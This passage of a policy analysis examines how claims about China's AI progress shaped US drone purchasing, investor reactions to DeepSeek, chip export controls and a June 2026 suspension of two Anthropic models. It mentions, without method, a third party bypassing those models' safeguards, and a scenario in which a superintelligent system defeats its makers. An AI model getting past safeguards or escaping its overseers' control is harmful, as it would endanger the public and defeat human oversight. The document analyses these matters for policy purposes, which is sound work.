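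Forecasts about China had even less influence on the second round of Replicator, which bought defences against drones. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin chose that focus after drone attacks in the Middle East and Ukraine and drone sightings over American bases. In November 2025 the Army said it would try to buy at least a million drones over two to three years, and perhaps millions a year after that. Those purchases would continue well beyond 2027, so that date is unlikely to be the main reason for them.

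Industrial policy also influenced military purchasing. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted Replicator's spending raised to $5 billion a year, partly to rebuild a competitive defence industry. By November 2024 more than 30 companies had won Replicator contracts, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defence contractors. Such companies have their own reasons to encourage talk of a race.

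Budget rules also encourage haste. GAO found that Pentagon officials award large contracts quickly partly because they fear losing the money to another programme. They would have this incentive whatever China did, but they can justify moving quickly more easily when they can point to a threat from China.

That argument probably mattered most in overcoming resistance. Wars usually give officials the money and political support to bypass normal procedures, as they did for Gates's armoured vehicles. The United States was not fighting China in 2023, and Hicks and Sherman say the urgency came instead from the threat of Chinese aggression. By the time the intelligence agencies played down 2027, officials had so many other justifications for the drone purchases that the change gave them little reason to cancel.

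## How have catch-up claims moved investment?

Investors can act on a claim about a rival's AI within hours, while the Pentagon takes months or years. On 27 January 2025 the American chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company in history, after the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have matched the best American models for about $6 million. That figure was probably accurate, but it covered much less than many people thought.

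### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek had published the figure a month earlier, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. In the same passage, DeepSeek said that this cost excluded its earlier research and experiments.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason step by step. It did not disclose the cost of that extra training until September, when it gave a figure of $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In January, investors were therefore reacting to the release of R1 and the training cost of V3.

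Outsiders could roughly check the V3 figure using public information. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the 2.664 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for the main stage, the chips would have had to run at 23% to 35% of their top speed, depending on the numerical precision. This is plausible, since Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for similar training.

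*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result, predicting 2.5 million chip-hours. Neither calculation is proof, because both rely on the number of tokens DeepSeek claims.

#### What the figure left out

A few days after the market fell, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek. It also estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. The two companies also used the chips for other work, so these figures aren't the price of V3 either.

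The true cost of developing V3 was probably in between. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for about 10% of research computing costs at OpenAI, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the computing used to develop V3 cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough because they did not measure DeepSeek and their percentages cover about a year of models at each company.

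DeepSeek's $6 million covered one training run, while the billions that many people compared it with were American companies' entire budgets. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered better than V3, for a few tens of millions of dollars. He estimated that the cost of a given level of performance fell about fourfold each year. V3 was also about a factor of two behind the leading American models of a year earlier, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much to train as those models.

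Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had reason to play down its achievement. But Patel and colleagues also thought V3 fitted the usual trend. They pointed out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1 and received none of the attention.

### One claim, opposite conclusions

Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January 2025 and the Nasdaq index by 3.1%, while Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) attributes the fall to doubts about heavy spending on AI infrastructure. CTV News reported that investors also feared DeepSeek's new models could threaten the dominance of American companies. These worries are separate, since China could catch up without reducing global demand for chips.

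Cheaper training reduces total spending only if demand for AI doesn't grow enough to offset the savings. If costs fall to a quarter, spending still rises when customers want more than four times as much. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use. Amodei argued that efficiency leads AI companies to "spend more, not less", and found the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling. Patel and colleagues thought people overused the Jevons argument, but reported that demand for DeepSeek's models was already pushing up chip prices.

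David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said R1 showed that President Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump rescinded it on the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model was almost certainly not his reason. Amodei thought DeepSeek's success made restrictions on chip sales to China more important. In September, ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* treated the $294,000 figure as evidence against the enormous spending of American technology companies.

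Investors' decision to sell on 27 January seems defensible, because the price could have fallen further while they read a technical report, and they could buy the shares back the next day. A company that cancelled a data centre for the same reason would have been harder to defend, because it had time to check the figures.

#### Spending after the shock

The large technology companies did not cut back. Microsoft and Meta said within days that they would keep to their plans for 2025. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives these totals for the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres:

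| Year | Capital spending | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (estimate) | $777 billion | +87% |

The boom in capital spending began before DeepSeek released R1. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* puts the growth at about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4, almost two years before R1. Growth was still accelerating in the third quarter of 2026, when Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late.

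China seems to have played a small part in these decisions. *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026) quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who said the four companies saw computing for AI as a winner-take-all market and that "none of them is willing to lose". On his account, they mostly feared each other. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, cited exceptionally strong customer demand, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. A catch-up claim can therefore change market values by hundreds of billions of dollars in a day with almost no effect on investment in AI computing.

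### The call for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress, as its first recommendation, to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

The Commission offered no evidence for that claim. Its report runs to almost 800 pages but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending the American programme. The report documents China's ambition to lead the world in AI, but China's 2017 plan, which set this goal, measured success largely by the size of the industry, with a target of one trillion yuan by 2030. The Commission also called OpenAI, a company, an AI model, and defined AGI both as matching people and as surpassing them.

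Later evidence mostly points the other way. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. DeepSeek began with High-Flyer's money because outside investors had little interest in AI at the time.

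China could still have a secret programme, and the heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI. But Congress could have asked the intelligence agencies to assess the claim for a tiny fraction of what the US programme would cost. Funding that programme without asking them first would have been premature unless a delay of a few months was likely to be disastrous, and the Commission did not show that it was.

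#### Would such a race defeat its own purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence and argues that they are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack or sabotage the project. The United States could avoid such a response only if China did not understand the danger, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race itself.

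An American success would also be dangerous. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could defeat its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Some invented payoffs show how this works:

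| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 1 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival holds back with probability r, holding back is worth 1 + 3r to the state and racing is worth 2 + r. The state should therefore hold back if r is more than one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3, the state should race regardless of what it believes about its rival.

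Helberg's claim matters a great deal in a trust dilemma because a false belief that China is racing would be enough to make the United States race. China could then cite the American programme as a reason to start its own.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is weakest on verification. They expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but companies now develop their most powerful models in ordinary commercial data centres. The argument also applies only to a race for decisive advantage, and they accept that the United States can seek a general lead in technology without such a race.

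### Who supplies the claims?

Many warnings about Chinese AI come from companies that would profit if the government believed them. Helberg was advising Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces, when his Commission made its recommendation. Karp has argued that either the United States or its adversaries will "own AI". Transformer reports that Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion while pressing for more military spending on AI.

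Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Alexandr Wang, its chief executive at the time, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In private investment, however, Chinese developers spend a fraction of what their Western competitors do. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

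The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Language models also improved greatly in those years, so lobbying may not have caused the rise.

OpenAI has used the argument for longer than most. According to Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its 2025 advice on the American government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with it to support data centres, government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules.

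Companies have also cited competition with China to oppose regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning, which gives up safety rules for speed, the "Regulation Sacrifice", and quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030".

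Companies tend to draw conclusions from the competition that suit their business. Anthropic, which sells models, wants to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for a trillion-dollar construction programme to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He may have been sincere, since people who believe a forecast often invest accordingly.

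#### The case that the threat is real

In January 2025, Amodei made a serious case for keeping advanced chips from China. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. If China could get them, it might devote more of its talent and money to military uses than the United States would, and it already had a large industrial base. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might use a temporary lead to build still better AI and make the lead last.

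DeepSeek's R1 supported part of this case by showing that Chinese engineers could come close to the leading American models within months. Anyone could download and test it, as US government evaluators later did. But R1 gave no evidence about what the Chinese government intended to do with AI, or whether a short lead would become permanent.

### Threat inflation or honest error?

Threat inflation means creating more alarm about a danger than a disinterested reading of the evidence would justify. Honest analysts can also overestimate a rival, so neither a false warning nor a series of warnings that err in the same direction proves inflation. Abiri cites work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon on common mental biases that favour hawkish policies. During the missile gap, even the services that wanted low forecasts overestimated the Soviet force.

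How forecasters treat evidence is a better sign of their honesty than whether they turn out to be right. An honest forecaster should explain the basis for a claim and scale it back when the facts don't support it. A company should also tell officials and investors the same thing. If it warns Congress that China is about to overtake it while assuring shareholders that its lead is secure, it is giving at least one of them a distorted account.

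Amodei does fairly well by this standard. He gave figures, admitted what he could not verify and said many fears about DeepSeek were greatly overstated. His Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also called DeepSeek over-hyped, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. But playing down DeepSeek helped Anthropic argue that the chip restrictions were working. Amodei took DeepSeek's success as a reason to tighten the restrictions, and he could have taken its failure as proof that they worked, so it's hard to see what DeepSeek could have done to change his conclusion.

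The Commission does worse, because it recommended a huge programme without offering evidence that its rival had one. It may have been careless rather than deliberately trying to frighten Congress, but its published report doesn't show which.

### Europe's argument for computing power

European leaders also use the fear of falling behind to justify investment, but Europe trails both the United States and China. In April 2025 the European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which Abiri cites for its goal of making Europe a "global leader" in AI. The plan proposed a €20 billion fund to help build up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

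Europe's shortage of computing power is much easier to verify than a secret Chinese AGI programme, because analysts can count data centres and chip purchases. It is less clear that more chips would let European companies catch up. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about a fiftieth of what one gigafactory would hold. A sceptic could conclude that Europe mainly lacks engineers and investors willing to take risks. A supporter of the gigafactories could reply that DeepSeek had access to tens of thousands of other chips for its experiments, and that European researchers need the same.

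A gigafactory could still be useful if Europe were less far behind than its leaders feared, because hospitals, manufacturers and universities could rent the computing power. If they didn't want it, many of the chips would sit unused as they aged.

### Which investments keep their value?

A useful test is whether an investment would still be worth making if the rival were several years further behind. Power plants and grid connections usually pass because other users need electricity, but chips may not. Suppose a company spends $60 million on chips that will be worthless in five years, and $40 million on a building and its power supply. If a catch-up claim leads it to build two years before it has customers, the chips will lose about $24 million in value during that time, while the building and power supply will lose much less.

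| Investment | What remains if the claim was false |
|---|---|
| Power supply and grid connections | Most of the value, if other users are nearby |
| Data-centre chips | A few years of computing, if customers want it |
| A model rushed out to beat a rival | A product that newer models soon replace |
| A secret government AGI programme | Trained staff and some research, with few other buyers |

Money spent on a lead in AI models may buy little even if a catch-up claim is true. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI competition has no finish line and that the leader's discoveries soon help its rivals. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from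 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson note that leaders in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades, because the work takes factories, capital and skills that are hard to copy. They therefore see chip design, chipmaking equipment, data centres and power as better routes to a lasting lead. The main objection is that AI might learn to improve itself so quickly that a few months' advantage would keep growing. They doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. If they are wrong, investing in a rushed model could bring far higher returns than investing in a power station.

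Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* describes what the historian John Turner calls a "useful bubble", such as the nineteenth-century railway boom, in which investors may lose money but leave valuable infrastructure behind. Unlike a pension fund that bought the shares, a government can count those wider benefits when it decides whether to build.

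## Were restrictions imposed before the claims behind them were checked?

The United States has twice imposed major AI restrictions before outsiders could check the claims behind them. In October 2022 it cut off China's access to advanced chips, and in June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two American AI models. The chip controls are easier to defend, because the most important claims behind them were forecasts that no quick test could have settled.

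### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS gave mainly military reasons in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), saying that China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make faster and more accurate military decisions. It also cited human rights abuses.

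Three weeks earlier, the White House had set a broader aim. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. BIS repeated that phrase when it briefed the public on the new rules, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

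Justifying the military aim requires evidence of whether Chinese forces use American chips and how much they would lose without them. The aim of a large lead requires no military evidence, because any Chinese progress reduces the lead. It also has no stopping point, since no measurement could show that the lead was already as large as possible.

*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that blocking chip sales alone would have handed Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese chip designers, so the US government also restricted the software for designing chips, the machines for making them and the components of those machines. A chip needed a licence if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and BIS would normally refuse the licence. The government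 planned to keep these limits fixed so that China would fall further behind as the best chips improved. It also tried to shut down an advanced production line that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, already had.

#### What was known about military use

The public evidence was thin. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had studied 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. CSET's *Silicon Twist* reports 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs. DeepSeek later used about 20 times as many chips to train V3. But the count left out secret contracts, and the Chinese military often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies that themselves used American chips.

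CSET also showed why narrower controls had failed. Probably none of the 97 chips had needed an export licence, and none of the seven suppliers was on an American blacklist. According to CSIS, the United States stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university in 2015, but the university got them through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. These failures were a good reason to control chips by performance instead of by buyer. Yet CSET warned that a nationwide embargo might harm American security and trade.

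Officials presumably knew more than they published. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, supported the rules and noted that most of the military details were classified. They advised the administration to share more intelligence with the Netherlands, whose companies make essential chipmaking machines and whose government did not yet see a direct enough threat. The Dutch had sales to protect, but they were also the closest thing to an outside reviewer, and they were not convinced by the evidence they had in 2022.

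Later research supports the claim that the Chinese military wants American chips. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes hundreds of requests by the military for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. One military laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the US government does not allow China to buy. Other units asked for systems built on DeepSeek's models, including one to control a group of uncrewed vehicles. Since DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, the military can benefit from those chips without buying any.

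It is still hard to say how much difference this makes, because McFaul and Bresnick could not assess the scale of the military's use of American chips, and procurement requests do not show that chips were delivered. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that military buyers sought specific models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of these requests were for two Nvidia chips that the controls now cover. The figures come from Costello's (2026) analysis of more than 3,800 procurement records in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*. The requests are evidence that the Chinese military wanted the chips, but Costello also found that the controls caused friction and shortages without ending its access.

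#### Could the government have waited?

Delaying the restrictions had definite drawbacks. Nvidia was about to sell the H100, a much faster chip than its predecessor. According to CSIS, Chinese companies expected controls on chipmaking equipment and were already buying far more of it than their customers' demand justified. A long public inquiry would have given them time to buy more.

Some critics wanted to save the restriction for later because the computing power needed to train a leading model was doubling about every ten months, so cutting China off would hurt it more each year. Rasser and Wolf replied that researchers might find methods that needed less computing. They also thought that forecasts of a secretive rival's progress were too unreliable for anyone to pick the best moment. Their argument for acting early is reasonable, but it would apply in almost any year.

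BIS put the chip restrictions into effect two weeks after announcing them and accepted public comments for 60 days, so it heard most objections after it had acted. On the available evidence, the restrictions were probably not premature. A few more months of study might have produced a more accurate count of military purchases but would not have settled how much AI would matter to armies in 2030.

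The case for waiting was stronger for manufacturing equipment. Japanese and Dutch companies could have replaced some of the American machines within months, so the equipment controls depended on allies who had not agreed to join. But American officials had been talking to those allies since President Biden took office, and may have hoped to persuade them by giving up American sales first.

### Four years of changes

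The government has changed the rules many times since:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | BIS closes loopholes in the 2022 controls |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
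| July 2025 | The administration says it will grant licences for the H20 |
| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to advanced chips |

Much of the early tightening was a response to Nvidia. Within weeks of the first rules, the company offered China the A800, which calculated about as fast as an existing chip but exchanged data just slowly enough to stay within the limits. After BIS tightened the rules to cover the A800, Nvidia designed the H20, which was slower still.

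The administration reversed its position on the H20 within three months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the July decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. The chip and its possible military uses had not changed since April, so bargaining probably explains the reversal better than any new evidence about China. Also in July, a Chinese military buyer asked for a server with H20 chips to run simulations, according to McFaul and Bresnick.

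The H200 decision came with a narrow check. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a laboratory in the United States with no financial interest in the sale to confirm the chips' performance before they leave the country. Exporters must also show that American customers will not have to wait, and shipments to China cannot exceed half of a product's American sales. The laboratory test cannot establish what the buyer will do with the chips. For that, BIS relies on the buyer's promises to screen its customers.

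#### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also get around the controls on physical sales by renting American chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and training models on them from China. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

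The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 760 H200 chips, or a little more than a third of the computing power on which DeepSeek trained V3. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

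The control can apply to chips bought years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need a licence if it starts renting its existing chips to Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one.

As in 2022, BIS invited comments only after issuing the rule. This time, however, the main factual claim behind it, that Chinese companies were renting American chips abroad, was already well supported. Few people doubted it, and the *Financial Times* had reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models that way. It was less clear how much the rule would slow Chinese companies. Officials also seem to have disagreed about whether to issue the rule, since BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

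### How a restriction changes the gap

A government that restricts a rival's access to chips changes the gap it is worried about, which makes the original claim harder to check. If Chinese models then fall further behind, officials can say the controls worked, but the claim that China was about to catch up may have been wrong from the start.

A restriction's effect can be estimated from how much computing power it could remove. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI computing power by remote access and a further fifth from smuggled chips, according to the Hindustan Times. If China's total supply would otherwise double every year, losing remote access would set it back by about five months, and losing the smuggled chips as well would set it back by about ten months in total.

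Those figures are delays in computing power. The delay in AI capability would be shorter if Chinese engineers found ways to do more with fewer chips, as DeepSeek had before, but could be longer if a chip shortage meant fewer experiments and so fewer discoveries. The estimate also assumes that nobody finds a new supplier, whereas one Chinese consultant expects middlemen to rent computing power in places such as Japan and Kazakhstan.

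Chinese companies do report delays and shortages. In a call with analysts, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Executives have little reason to invent bad news for shareholders, although they could also blame a shortage for a disappointing model. Smaller developers may suffer more, since they need to keep releasing new models to raise money.

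#### Domestic chips

China is also replacing American chips with its own. Huawei supplied about a fifth of China's AI processors in 2025, twice its share two years earlier, and the bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% by 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

The domestic share of China's computing power can rise without China making many more chips. Suppose China uses 100 units of computing power, 40 of them from domestic chips. The domestic share would reach 90% if domestic production grew to 90 units and imports fell to 10. It would also reach 90% if domestic production stayed at 40 and imports fell to about 4, but China would then have less than half of its original computing power. To know whether controls are speeding up self-reliance, analysts need to measure domestic chip production as well as market share.

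The evidence on production is mixed. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC is expanding slowly and still cannot make the most advanced chips. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type of memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Much of the difficulty comes from a lack of advanced chipmaking machines, so the equipment controls seem to be having an effect.

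Restrictions also give the rival a reason to hide what it has. Costello found that "domestic" Chinese servers contained disguised American processors and that military buyers relied increasingly on shell companies. In 2020 CSET could learn much from published contracts that named the chips. A control that leads the military to hide such purchases reduces its supply of chips, but also makes later claims about that supply harder to test.

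### Should the United States act while it can?

Anthropic's *2028* bases its case for locking in an American lead on two scenarios. In the first, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and curbs distillation. Its lead grows, and China doesn't match the abilities that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the government does nothing more or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by deploying them faster across its economy and armed forces.

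Anthropic describes two of at least four possible futures, one in which the United States acts and succeeds and one in which it doesn't act and fails. It leaves out a future in which the United States tightens its controls and China catches up anyway, and one in which China stays behind without further controls. The first omission matters most, because critics of the controls expect roughly that outcome.

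Anthropic did address their main objection, that cutting China off will make it build a better chip industry of its own. It pointed out that Beijing started its largest chip programmes years before the controls and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind. It cited an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. It also argued that a lead in computing power builds on itself, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and increasingly use AI to develop the next models.

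Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American technology companies in China, draws the opposite conclusion in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He argues that denying China chips speeds up its search for alternatives and leaves Washington with less to bargain with. He notes that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank while the controls tightened. Anthropic agrees that the gap is small but blames smuggling, rented chips and distillation.

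Both explanations fit the record so far, and the remote-access rule offers a way to test them. It closes one of the loopholes Anthropic complained about, and American developers have also acted against distillation. If Anthropic is right, the gap should grow noticeably in 2027. If Chinese developers lose much of their computing power and the gap stays the same, Graylin's view will look stronger. The test would be far from perfect, because many other things will change that year, but it would be more useful if both sides wrote down their predictions now.

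Two earlier cases give the critics some support. In the early 2000s American officials talked of keeping China two generations behind in computer processors, which led China to try harder to build its own chip industry, according to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*. The United States also banned exports of strong encryption software until 1999, and foreign companies began to take the market from American ones. Advanced chips are harder to replace than encryption software, which programmers anywhere could write, because the most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can make.

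China's behaviour complicates both arguments. When the United States allowed sales of the H200, Beijing in effect blocked imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. Loosening the controls may therefore no longer keep China dependent on American technology. A critic could reply that Beijing came to distrust American suppliers because of the earlier restrictions.

#### How soon will powerful AI arrive?

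The main disagreement may be about when very powerful AI will arrive. If it arrives within a few years, controls could keep China from using it widely at the most important moment. If it takes much longer, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then, and American companies will have lost revenue for nothing, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*.

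Suppose that a control brings a gain of 100 if powerful AI arrives before China can make enough of its own chips, and a loss of 60 if it arrives later. The control is worthwhile if the chance of an early arrival is above 37.5%. Someone who puts that chance at 70% would expect to gain 52, while someone who puts it at 20% would expect to lose 28. The two could agree about everything Chinese AI can do today and still disagree about the control.

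Testing Chinese models more carefully would therefore not settle the argument over chip controls. Tracking the output of Chinese chip factories would help more, because it would show how long the controls are likely to matter.

### The directive of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

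The claim behind the order was about an American model's safeguards, not about what a rival's AI could do. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, such as planning a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government seemed to believe it had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards.

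#### Why a window was involved

The connection with China was the White House's conclusion that American companies and agencies had a limited time to find and repair software flaws before adversaries acquired tools similar to Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. Ferren describes this conclusion in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to the model in April 2026 because it was unusually good at finding such flaws. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

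A bypass could have ended that period early by giving attackers access to an American model. But turning the models off also took them away from defenders. If Chinese developers were three to eight months behind, as Ferren reports, an 18-day suspension used up 7% to 20% of the defenders' time. The loss was smaller than that because defenders could still use other models.

#### Who made the claim, and who checked it?

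Lutnick sent the order in a letter to Amodei after a third party reported being able to bypass the safeguards, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders know about the claim mainly from Anthropic and press reports.

Anthropic said the reported weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. R Street says the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. A cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings thought the order would hurt the country's defences. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and R Street opposes this kind of regulation, but the government could have tested their claims.

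The government's reasons are harder to reconstruct. Ferren reports that White House officials changed their minds because outsiders had gained access to restricted models and because people could, in limited cases, get past the safeguards of public models. Officials may also have had secret evidence that somebody was already exploiting the weakness. If so, a quick suspension could have prevented serious harm. The government could also reverse a suspension more easily than most export controls.

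The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). There seems to be no public account of what, if anything, the government tested in those 18 days. The withdrawal does not prove that the original claim was false, since Anthropic might have fixed the weakness or the government might have decided that it was less serious than it first seemed.

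#### Was the order premature?

On the public evidence, the restrictions were probably imposed before the claims behind them were checked. A check would have been unusually easy, because Anthropic ran the models on systems it controlled and had good reason to cooperate. Officials could have asked it to reproduce the reported bypass, then asked independent experts whether the results gave an attacker anything that other public models did not. That might have taken a few days, during which Anthropic could have limited the models' most dangerous uses.

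Stronger evidence that someone was misusing the models could change this judgment. But the order was poorly designed as a holding measure, because it gave no reasons that Anthropic could answer and covered far more people than the concern seemed to require. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department often sends private letters requiring licences for chip sales to particular customers, but calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

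Some of the harm may also outlast the order, since Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other leaders that the order showed the danger of relying on American models.

The secrecy also made other explanations more plausible. In February the Trump administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out. Nothing published proves this, but the government could have addressed the suspicion by explaining its concern and treating similar models alike.

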